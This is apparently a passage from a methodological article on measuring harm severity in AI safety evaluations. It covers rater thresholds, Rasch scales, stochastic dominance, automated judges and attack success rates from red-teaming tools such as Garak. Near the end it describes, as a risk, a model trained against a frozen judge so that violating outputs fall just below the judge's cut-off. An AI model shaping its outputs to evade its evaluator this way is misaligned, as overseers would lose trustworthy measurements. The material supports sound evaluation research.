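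Assuming that errors are independent can also bias the estimates. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times. On a balanced set of correct and incorrect answers, the ten judgments contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard latent-class model, which assumes independent errors, underestimated the language models' total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels.

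Zhang and Martinez improved the results by allowing items within a class to differ in how often a model accepts them. On the balanced set, the 95% intervals for this error rate and for the share of correct answers then contained the true value 90% of the time. Whether an answer matches a reference is close to a yes/no question. If raters perceive severity with error, harmful outputs would also break the independence assumption, because raters would flag an output just above their thresholds about half the time but a much worse one almost always.

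### Are Rasch measures interval measures?

Advocates of the Rasch model claim that it turns ordered ratings into an interval scale. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* calls the model necessary and sufficient for this purpose and says the resulting measures are strictly linear. Kennedy and colleagues compare their hate-speech scale to a temperature scale.

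If the model fits, raising an output's severity by one logit multiplies its odds of being flagged by about 2.72, whatever its initial severity and whoever judges it. This condition is strong, and the data can contradict it. The theory of additive conjoint measurement explains why such a regularity supports an interval scale.

Equal steps in logits need not be equal steps in harm. The exponential scale s = e^θ, like the distortion by powers of 10 described earlier, fits the same labels, but equal differences in θ become equal ratios in s. The choice of scale can decide which system looks worse. Suppose one system produces outputs at 0, 0 and 3 logits, and another produces three outputs at 1.2. The second system has the higher mean in logits (1.2 against 1.0), but the first has the higher mean on the s scale (7.4 against 3.3).

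Pass/fail labels don't show whether the additive logit scale or its multiplicative counterpart, if either, is proportional to harm. An evaluator needs to know this to tell which system does more harm on average. Logits are still a reasonable convention, because adding is simpler than multiplying, and physicists also choose convenient forms for their scales.

The role of error is also disputed. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* explains that Rasch distances depend on random error. As raters become more careful, the same outputs move further apart in logits, whereas more careful readings of a ruler give a more accurate length. Engineers who use dither also rely on noise, but they know its size, while Rasch analysts have to use the noise as their unit.

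A more practical disagreement concerns raters who don't fit the model. Statisticians usually respond to a poor fit by changing the model, for example by giving each rater a separate discrimination. The opposite view, associated with Winsteps, is that data which don't fit the model distort the measurement. Kennedy and colleagues accordingly used fit statistics, among other checks, to remove raters whose labels seemed poor. This makes sense if those raters were careless. If they had noticed a harm that the others missed, removing them would improve the fit but make the scale less sensitive to that harm.

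## From single outputs to whole systems

Most safety evaluations compare systems using hundreds or thousands of outputs from each. Suppose every system answers the same prompts, and one judge labels all the outputs without error, using a single threshold τ. Let S(t) be the share of a system's outputs with severity above t. The system's flag rate is S(τ), the height of this curve at τ. The analyst knows this height but not the value of τ.

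### Rankings that depend on the threshold

Error-free judges with different thresholds never put two outputs in opposite orders, because each output has a single severity. They can put two systems in opposite orders. Let the severities of system A's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of system B's a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. B's outputs are milder on average but vary more. The judge would flag these shares:

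| Threshold | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 69.1% | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

At threshold 1, for example, the cut-off is one standard deviation above A's mean but two thirds of a standard deviation above B's. A judge with a threshold below 0.5 finds A worse, and a judge with a higher threshold finds B worse. Neither is mistaken, and judging more outputs would confirm both results.

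Random error in the judge's perception changes the threshold at which she would flag both systems equally often. If her errors are normal with standard deviation 1, they add to the spread of both systems and move this crossing point from 0.5 to 0.81. If her threshold is 0.7, errors of this size change the system she flags more often from B to A.

### Stochastic dominance

The ranking can't reverse if one system has at least as large a share of outputs as the other above every possible threshold, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Dominance also protects the ranking against random error, provided the judge's chance of flagging an output rises with its severity. A noisy judge acts like one who draws a new threshold for each output, and the dominant system has at least as large a share of outputs above any threshold she might draw.

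Dominance also determines which system has the higher mean severity under any increasing relabelling of the scale. If the curves cross, some increasing relabelling will reverse the order of the means. When a relabelling is almost flat except for a steep rise at t, the mean depends almost entirely on the share of outputs above t, so the analyst can favour either system by choosing which side of the crossing to place the rise on.

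Flag rates at a few thresholds can limit where the curves might cross. In the opening example of two teams, strict raters would flag 5% of team A's outputs and 60% of team B's, and lenient raters would flag none of team A's and 5% of team B's. So at any severity level above the strict threshold, the share of outputs that exceed that level is at least as large for team B as for team A. The curves could cross only among outputs that even the strict raters pass.

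This check isn't possible with only one flag rate per system. Two normal distributions avoid crossing only if they have the same standard deviation, and one flag rate isn't enough to determine a standard deviation. For example, System B's flag rate of 25.2% at threshold 1 would also fit a system with mean 0.33 and standard deviation 1.

### The dispute over happiness surveys

Economists have argued about the same problem in research on happiness. The US General Social Survey asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers use the answers to compare groups' average happiness. The groups correspond to systems, the people correspond to outputs, and two thresholds separate the three answers. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, concluded that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

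Bond and Lang's (2018) argument applies even if everyone uses the same thresholds. In the empirical appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, they set out three conditions that must hold before an analyst who assumes nothing about how happiness is distributed can rank one group higher: nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest answer, nobody in the other group chooses the highest, and the happier group's share of highest answers is at least the other group's share of middle answers. No groups they compared met these conditions. For pass/fail labels, the equivalent condition is that the judge flags every output of one system and none of the other's.

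Researchers usually assume a normal distribution instead. A draft of *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2016) gives an invented example with the thresholds set at 0 and 1. In the first group, 20% are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy. In the second, the shares are 28%, 53% and 19%. The second group has a higher estimated mean (0.60 against 0.50) and a higher standard deviation (0.68 against 0.59), so the two distributions cross at about the 13th percentile.

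Their theorem covers the normal, logistic and other distributions that can differ between groups only in a centre m and a spread s. If the spreads differ, the curves cross at

(m₂s₁ − m₁s₂)/(s₁ − s₂),

which is 0.5 for systems A and B. Some increasing transformation must then reverse the means. Bond and Lang use exponential ones, which replace θ with e^(cθ) for a positive number c. The mean of a normal distribution becomes e^(cm + c²s²/2), so a larger spread raises it.

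Systems A and B have equal means on the new scale when c = 0.25, where each extra point of severity multiplies harm by about 1.28. If each point multiplies harm by 1.65 (c = 0.5), the means are 1.13 for A and 1.87 for B. B then does more harm on average, although its mean severity on the original scale is lower. That much distortion is plausible for a scale that runs from insults to mass poisoning.

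Bond and Lang tested nine well-known findings and could reverse standard results with transformations they considered plausible. In the 2016 draft, for instance, Ghana ranks fourth of 57 countries in mean happiness if happiness is assumed to be normally distributed, first if the distribution has a long tail of very happy people, and 55th if it has a similar tail of very unhappy people.

### Replies based on medians and plausibility

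*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2019) accepts the theorem but recommends comparing medians, because no increasing transformation can reverse their order. In normal and logistic models, the median equals the mean, so researchers can keep many of their earlier estimates by reinterpreting them as statements about medians.

An increasing transformation can't reverse the order at any other percentile either, but different percentiles can rank the systems differently. A has the higher median severity, 0 against −1, while B has the higher 99th percentile, about 6.0 against 2.3. A is higher at every percentile up to the 69th, and B is higher after that. Safety evaluators usually care more about the worst outputs than the median one, so the choice of percentile matters more to them than it does in a typical happiness survey.

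Chen and colleagues study three or more categories, but pass/fail labels from one error-free judge also give some information about percentiles. With a threshold of 1, the judge passes 84.1% of A's outputs and 74.8% of B's. Her threshold is therefore above A's 80th percentile and below B's, so B's 80th percentile is more severe on any scale. The same is true of every percentile between the two pass rates. The labels don't show which system is more severe at any other percentile, including the median.

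Chen and colleagues also discuss an argument that policymakers might care about how many people reach a sufficient level of welfare rather than about the average. Similarly, if a judge's threshold falls at a level of harm that matters, such as the point at which instructions become usable, the flag rate measures how often outputs reach that level, and the evaluator doesn't need the mean severity.

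Another reply concerns how much distortion is believable. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a review of the debate, traces it back to Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), who showed that relabelling survey answers can change the sign of a regression result. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) prove in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that such a reversal is impossible when the cumulative shares (the shares at or below each answer) all move in the same direction.

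In Kaiser and Vendrik's main example, as income per head rose in the United States, the shares of both "very happy" and "not too happy" people fell. Average happiness falls if the three answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, but rises if the gap between the lowest two scores is more than 2.11 times the gap between the highest two. Kaiser and Vendrik grant that such a ratio might be plausible, but no choice of scores makes the rise statistically significant.

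Bond and Lang's method produced a significant reversal, mainly because it allows people who give the same answer to differ in happiness. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals by this method highly speculative when relabelling alone can't produce them. They also cite evidence that people use response scales roughly linearly, though less so when a scale has only three answers. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

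Their objection is strong when the curves cross far from the data. If one system has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.1, the curves cross at −10, where neither system has any outputs in practice. Reversing the order of the means with Bond and Lang's exponential transformation would require a scale on which each one-point step counts more than 13,000 times as much as the step above it.

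But pass/fail labels satisfy Kaiser and Vendrik's condition automatically. They have only one cumulative share, the pass rate, so relabelling "pass" and "fail" cannot reverse a comparison of flag rates. The mean severities can still have the opposite order, as those of A and B do at threshold 1. The reply also requires ignoring differences within a category, but the gap between poisoning one person and poisoning a city lies entirely within "fail".

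### How often and how badly a system fails

A system's contribution to harm depends on how often it fails and how severe those failures are. Suppose a judge flags 4% of one system's outputs, with a mean severity of 3, and 2% of another's, with a mean severity of 9. The flagged outputs contribute

0.04 × 3 = 0.12 and 0.02 × 9 = 0.18

per output produced. The second system fails half as often but contributes 50% more harm.

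This calculation requires an interval scale with a meaningful zero, which Stevens called a ratio scale. If the analyst moves the origin so that every severity rises by 10, the contributions become 0.52 and 0.38, and the first system looks worse. Any upward shift of more than 3 reverses the order. A change of unit is harmless because it multiplies both numbers equally, but a nonlinear rescaling can also reverse the order, even if it leaves zero in place. For example, if all of each system's failures lie at its mean severity, replacing severities with their square roots gives about 0.069 and 0.060. The calculation also assumes that every output the judge passes does no harm.

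The mean severity of flagged outputs depends on the threshold too. For systems A and B, the means are 0.5 and 1.7 at threshold −0.5, and 1.5 and 2.8 at threshold 1. A stricter judge also flags milder outputs, which lowers the mean even though the systems' outputs are the same.

For similar reasons, a smaller share of failures being grave isn't always an improvement. If a system had 10 grave and 10 mild failures last year and has 10 grave and 90 mild ones this year, the grave share has fallen from 50% to 10%, but the number of grave failures hasn't changed.

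### Graded failures in OpenAI's safe-completion study

Some evaluators now grade failures by severity as well as counting them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., OpenAI, 2025) compares two kinds of safety training. Refusal training teaches a model to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. Safe-completion training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, and penalises severe violations more heavily than borderline ones.

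The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so training depends on the severity values themselves and not just their order. An answer with helpfulness 1 and a borderline violation that the grader scores at 0.5 for safety earns less than an answer with helpfulness 0.6 and safety 1. If the grader had scored the same violation at 0.7, the first answer would earn more.

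Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The production pair was o3, trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe completions, and these two models also differed in other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic. One automated grader marked answers safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. Another, which was not given the policy, graded harm as negligible, low, moderate or high.

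This second scale combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. A moderate harm counts as "low" if it is unlikely, so the levels are closer to expected harm than to severity alone. Across benign, ambiguous and malicious prompts, the unsafe answers of both safe-completion models tended to have lower harm levels than those of the refusal-trained models.

The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among answers marked unsafe, 42.7% of o3's were moderate or high in harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), a 66% drop. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so its rate of moderate or high failures per answer must be more than 66% lower than o3's, and the drop in share can't be due to added mild failures.

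In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model failed slightly more often than the refusal-trained model on malicious prompts about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures were probably less severe. A flag rate alone would have shown only a slight deterioration.

They also asked people to rate answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), without seeing OpenAI's policy. If ratings of 0 and 1 count as unsafe, the unsafe share in the controlled pair was 13% for the refusal-trained model and 10% for the safe-completion model, about a quarter lower. In the production pair, it was 15% for o3 and 10% for GPT-5 Thinking, a third lower. The share of answers rated 0 fell by more, 33% in the controlled pair and 50% in the production pair. Safe-completion training looks better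 at both cut-offs, but the size of the improvement depends on which one the evaluator reports.

### Severity of prompts and responses

The severity of a system's outputs also depends on what people ask it. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses human labels to compare the severity of each prompt with that of its response. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and sent each to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filtering off. They labelled prompts and responses independently as safe, low, medium or high in each category, and the paper takes the highest of each text's four labels as its overall severity.

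The flag rate for the responses depends heavily on where the evaluator draws the line:

| Lowest level that counts as a failure | Responses flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 141 | 11.28% |
| Medium | 46 | 3.68% |
| High | 7 | 0.56% |

By Hu and colleagues' count, 61% of responses were less severe than their prompts, 36% had the same level and 3% were more severe. Most responses in the middle group were safe answers to safe prompts. Their figures imply this breakdown:

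| Prompts | Response safe | Harmful but milder than the prompt | Harmful at the same level | More severe than the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 396 safe | 364 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 854 harmful | 745 | 18 | 83 | 8 |

Of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, 29 were low in severity, three were medium and none was high. An evaluator would need to test both safe and harmful prompts to find these failures as well as the high-severity ones. The annotators chose the prompts to cover every level, so neither the overall flag rate nor the severity distribution describes ordinary use.

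Comparing each response with its prompt sets a different threshold for each output, which can also change the ranking of systems. In a second test, Hu and colleagues gave six models the same 600 public prompts. The open model gpt-oss-120b had the lowest share of harmful responses, 8.0% against 11.5% for GPT-4.1. But 4.8% of its responses were more severe than the prompt, against 3.5% for GPT-4.1. This second difference is about eight responses and could be due to chance.

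### The thresholds inside a graded scale

A four-level scale has three thresholds, and the level of harm at each is as uncertain as it is for a pass/fail judge's threshold. Hu and colleagues originally labelled on a scale from 0 to 7 and counted both 0 and 1 as safe. Two annotators independently labelled 571 of the 1,250 records and settled disagreements with two other reviewers. One annotator then labelled the remaining 679, so more than half of the data depends on one person's thresholds.

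The levels also reflect what the scale's designers chose to measure. In one example, a user who mentioned an interest in bondage received advice on using restraints safely. The annotators rated this response high for sexual content because their rubric gives higher levels to more detailed material. A scale based on likely injury would probably rate it much lower.

Automated graders set different thresholds than human annotators. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 a rubric based on Microsoft's public definitions. Counting each category separately, the human annotators applied 146 harmful labels to the responses, GPT-5 applied 303, and DeepSeek applied about 121. On the prompts, GPT-5 applied only about 12% more than the annotators did. GPT-5 also graded the public test, so the results may exaggerate how often the six models' responses were more severe than their prompts.

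GPT-5 and the annotators differ in more than their thresholds. GPT-5 missed 76 of the annotators' 146 harmful labels, and a judge that differed from the annotators only in being stricter would not have missed them. It assigned a different level of harm to 20 of the 70 it found. Nearly half of its errors involved educational or explanatory text.

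## When the judge's threshold differs or moves

Comparisons between systems, studies or dates often involve more than one threshold. Suppose the severity of a model's outputs follows a standard normal distribution, and error-free raters flag 8% of them in March. Their threshold must be 1.405, because 8% of the distribution lies above that value. In September, different raters flag 5%. If the outputs are exactly as severe as before, the new raters' threshold is 1.645, and the difference of 0.24 standard deviations between the thresholds explains the whole fall.

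The labels fit just as well if the threshold stayed put and the outputs became 0.24 standard deviations milder. As long as the spread of severity is constant, the two flag rates determine only a difference:

change in threshold − change in mean severity = 0.24.

If the threshold rose by 0.50, for example, mean severity rose by 0.26, so the model got worse even though its flag rate fell by more than a third.

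Small differences in strictness matter most when flags are rare. Raising the threshold by 0.24 lowers a flag rate of 50% to 41%, a fall of about a fifth, but lowers a rate of 0.1% to 0.04%, a fall of more than half.

### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a system's response meets the ideal criterion, for a defined range of prompts and test conditions. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful when two conditions hold. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each rate accurately estimates its own probability.

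Their example of incoherence is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Safety studies can make the same mistake by counting failures differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that drew 392 responses per prompt for one test method and judged the most promising one, but drew only one response per prompt for the other method. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98%. The outputs and the judge's threshold could be identical in both cases.

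The choice of prompts can also make a test stricter than the policy it is meant to apply. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that another study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's rules on political activities. Answering one prompt would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be acceptable. If a judge flags every answer to such prompts, a high flag rate is weak evidence that the model violated the policy.

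Even with suitable prompts, the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true share of responses that violate the policy. Let h be the chance that the judge flags a violating response, and f the chance that it flags an acceptable one. The expected flag rate is

hα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each system's responses violate the policy, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected flag rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply that h is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the first system, while h is 0.90 and f is 0.30 for the second:

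0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, so they recommend reporting its error rates separately for each system. They cite two automated judges that often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

A judge's error rates can differ between systems even if it applies one threshold without random error. Suppose the policy line is at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the judge flags everything above 40. Two systems each produce 10% of their outputs above 50. The first produces another 5% between 40 and 50, and the second produces 30% there. Their flag rates are 15% and 40%, although they violate the policy equally often. The judge wrongly flags about 6% of the first system's acceptable outputs and 33% of the second's. An evaluator who measured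 the judge's errors on one system could not use those figures to correct the other's flag rate.

### Different judges on the same outputs

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, kept the outputs fixed and changed only the judge. They used Garak, an open-source program that sends adversarial prompts to a language model and reports an attack success rate for each category of prompt. Most of its built-in judges are simple rules that search for words or patterns. They compared these judges with Grok 4.1, which they gave general instructions for recognising a successful attack. The test covered about 23,000 responses from three models.

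The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those. Disagreement rates ranged from 1.3% to 97%.

Differences in strictness probably don't explain all of this disagreement. If two error-free judges differ only in their thresholds, their disagreement rate equals the gap between their flag rates. A disagreement rate of 97% would require almost all the responses to lie between the two thresholds. Keyword rules can also fail for reasons unrelated to severity. In one example from Erez and colleagues, a rule counted a refusal as a successful attack.

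They used GPT-5.2 as a referee to estimate which judge was more accurate. In the 22 categories with more than 5% disagreement, Grok matched the referee on 89% of responses and the built-in judges on 72%, although the built-in judges did better in four categories. These figures measure agreement with the referee, whose own threshold may be slightly strict. On 200 responses that one of the researchers also labelled, the referee and the researcher agreed on 93%. The referee flagged ten responses that the researcher passed, and passed four that the researcher flagged.

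*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of twelve essay-grading language models, provides more direct evidence about strictness. Each model scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school examination on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Compared with the human scores, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer, a spread of 219 points. Because the audit concerns essays, not safety, it shows only how far language models can differ when they apply the same written criteria.

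The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlations don't reflect differences in strictness, which show up when a pass mark is applied. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed according to the human scores but failed according to Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the stricter models.

Trained people can differ from each other much less than language models do. The audit also covered four sets of English essays that two trained raters had each scored. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the language models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

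Replacing a model with a newer version changed its strictness by these amounts on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Some new versions were stricter and others more lenient, so an evaluator can't assume that updates always shift scores in the same direction. In four of the five cases, agreement with the human scores also changed. A team that monitored only agreement could have noticed the change in those four cases, but couldn't have told whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient.

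In the audit, correcting for strictness did not demonstrably change the ranking of the models by agreement with human scores. Those scores came from websites that don't document who graded each essay, so they are a weak standard for what a strict grade is, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on them.

### Strict, lenient and reworded policies

An evaluator can try to set an automated judge's threshold by rewriting the policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how judges respond to such rewrites when marking records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The strict version of the policy used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", while the lenient version covered the same risks with phrases like "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations".

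Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators checked that each rewrite preserved it. Some rewrites changed the grammar, some replaced words with synonyms, and others moved exceptions into a section at the start. Judges sometimes change their labels when they see the same prompt again, so Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate of these changes from the rate measured after rewording.

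| Judge | Labels changed by the switch from strict to lenient | Labels changed by rewording, minus the background rate | Background rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

All but one of the 516 changes caused by the switch went from unsafe to safe, so the lenient policy raised the judges' thresholds. But it changed more than twice as many labels for DeepSeek as for Haiku, which shows that giving two judges the same policy doesn't give them the same threshold. The percentages would probably be lower on ordinary data, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases.

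Rewording had a much smaller effect. The most that any single type of rewrite changed was 10.4% of a judge's labels, when grammatical changes were tested on Gemini. Moving the exceptions changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's. Even for Gemini, switching from strict to lenient changed more than three times as many labels as any rewording did. These figures contradict Weng and colleagues' own conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

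Changes to a few per cent of labels can still matter when an evaluator is comparing flag rates of 8% and 5%, especially if most go the same way. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about review committees, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of labels, mostly from safe to unsafe. An evaluator could therefore raise the flag rate just by updating the policy's header.

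GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the test, showed no effect of rewording beyond the background rate, but one model isn't enough to show that more capable judges are generally immune. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under the main policy but the most affected under a second one, so evaluators need to test a judge with the policy they use.

### Judges compared at different thresholds

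Differences in threshold also make it harder to choose a judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how a judge reacts to small edits of a text. Invariance is the share of meaningless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict. Sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits (those that change the correct verdict) after which the judge changes its verdict. This is not the "sensitivity" of signal-detection theory. Moving the threshold can improve one of these measures and worsen the other.

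They prove that a judge with higher reported sensitivity can be the worse judge. Their proof doesn't specify the size of the better judge's advantage, so the following table uses ten percentage points. Each row corresponds to a different threshold for each judge.

| Sensitivity | Invariance of judge 1 | Invariance of judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |

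In every row, judge 1 changes its verdict equally often after meaningful and meaningless edits, so a change in its verdict carries no information about whether the meaning changed. Judge 2 has higher invariance at every level of sensitivity, and higher sensitivity at every level of invariance that both judges can reach. But a report that gives only their sensitivity at the default thresholds, 90% for judge 1 and 10% for judge 2, makes judge 1 appear much better, because it omits that judge 1 also changes its verdict after 90% of meaningless edits.

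Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges at matched invariance rather than matched numerical cut-offs, because two judges may use the same scale differently. In their own test, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, which is again not a safety task. They asked the judges for graded scores and chose cut-offs that gave invariance of at least 90%. The judges then kept their verdicts after 94.5% of meaningless edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of meaningful ones.

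Evaluators sometimes use a tool's default cut-off instead of choosing their own. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, a manual page for a toolkit that tests AI agents, describes a judge model that scores each attack from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, partial engagement 0.3, substantial harmful content 0.7, and a complete success 1. By default, any score of 0.3 or more counts as a breach. The page calls this deliberately cautious and advises raising the cut-off to 0.7 to count only substantial breaches.

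If 100 attacks produce 80 refusals, 12 cases of partial engagement, 5 substantial breaches and 3 complete successes, the attack success rate is 20% at the default cut-off and 8% at the higher one. The cut-off of 0.5 in the page's sample code also gives 8%, because the judge assigns each case to the nearest of the four reference points.

Publishing the cut-off makes a report easier to interpret but doesn't show what level of severity it corresponds to. The value 0.3 is a position on the judge's scale, and Strands Agents lets users replace the judge model. One model might rate a conversation as a refusal while another rates it as partial engagement, so two teams that both use 0.3 may draw the line at different levels of harm.

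### Raters who adjust to what they see

Human raters can change their thresholds without any change in instructions. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who continued to see the original mix did not make this shift.

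Warning participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer did not prevent the shift, nor did telling or paying them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, participants shifted the other way and called fewer dots blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in two tasks closer to safety rating. As threatening faces became rarer, participants judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. Other participants acted as an ethics board judging 240 research proposals, and they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals as unethical ones became rarer.

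Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, that feedback can reverse the effect. They repeated the dot experiment online, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analysed data from 51 participants. Without feedback, participants again called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When participants learned after each dot whether they had been right, they called fewer dots blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so mainly their thresholds had moved.

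Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more reluctant to say "yes". The second pattern is familiar from searches for rare targets. In an earlier simulation of airport baggage screening, people missed many more weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%.

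In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, participants judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, and feedback had the same effect. Without feedback, the shift towards saying "yes" appeared only among participants who had not already completed the part with feedback. Raters' previous training may therefore affect how they respond to a change in what they see.

Either shift would distort the measured progress of a model that is becoming safer. Suppose raters initially flag 8% of outputs, and the outputs then become half a standard deviation milder. At a constant threshold, the flag rate would fall to 2.8%. If the raters also became stricter by 0.3 standard deviations, it would fall only to 5.4%, hiding about half the improvement. If feedback made them more lenient by the same amount, the rate would fall to 1.4%, exaggerating the improvement.

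These experiments did not use trained safety raters applying a detailed written policy. Such a policy might reduce the shift, although telling participants to be consistent did not remove it when they judged dots. An evaluator can avoid assuming that raters' thresholds will or won't shift by keeping the mix of outputs constant, for example by adding severe outputs from earlier releases without identifying them to the raters.

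### The case for binary flags under a fixed policy

An evaluator may not need absolute severity. A company with a written policy has to decide whether an output is acceptable and whether a new release breaks the policy less often than the previous one. If an error-free judge applies the same threshold to both releases, a fall in the flag rate from 8% to 5% means that a smaller share of outputs lies above that threshold, whatever severity scale is used.

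The argument also holds for a noisy judge if its response function stays the same. If the flag rate changes by more than sampling error, the releases must differ in something the judge responds to. A pass/fail test with a fixed policy and a frozen judge is therefore a sound way to block outputs and to detect when a release has got worse by that judge's standard. The result applies only to the threshold in use, because a different threshold can reverse the ranking of two systems.

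To interpret the trend as a change in policy violations, the evaluator also needs h and f to stay constant between releases. Suppose the judge flags 90% of violations (h = 0.90) and 30% of non-violations (f = 0.30). If the true violation rate falls from 50% to 40%, the expected flag rate falls from 60% to 54%, which understates a 10-point drop as 6 points. If h or f differs between releases, the flag rate can even rise when violations fall, or fall when they rise.

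Such a change is likely if a developer trains a model against the judge that will later test it. Suppose the policy line is again at 50, but the frozen judge flags only outputs above 60. Training could replace all the outputs above 60 with outputs between 50 and 60. The flag rate would then fall to zero, but the model would violate the policy as often as before.

Freezing a judge doesn't make its individual decisions correct, either. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers for ten required elements. Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the elements they lacked, but overlooked only 0.1% of those they contained. A system that passes answers based on these scores would pass more answers than correct marking would. A common measure of internal consistency was 0.52 for both Haiku's verdicts and correct ones,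 so it didn't reveal this leniency. Zhu concludes that measuring how often a judge's decisions are correct requires labels already known to be right.

To keep the threshold itself constant, the evaluator has to fix the judge model's version, its instructions (including their layout) and the cut-off, as well as the policy document. A provider can change or withdraw a model it hosts. A team can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines. The evaluator also has to use the same range of prompts, the same number of responses per prompt and the same rule for combining them. If the raters are human, their training and feedback have to stay constant too.

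The handling of unusable results can matter as much as the judge's strictness. Gemini failed to return a readable verdict for 153 of the reworded policies that Weng and colleagues gave it. Counting these failures as changed labels raises the estimated effect of rewording from 7.6% to 26.6%. Strands Agents excludes attacks that end in an error from the attack success rate. If a new release causes more of these errors, its rate will cover a different selection of attacks.

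An evaluator can check whether a judge has changed by having it relabel a stored set of outputs at regular intervals. In the essay audit, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect each of the four larger version changes with at least 86% probability. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

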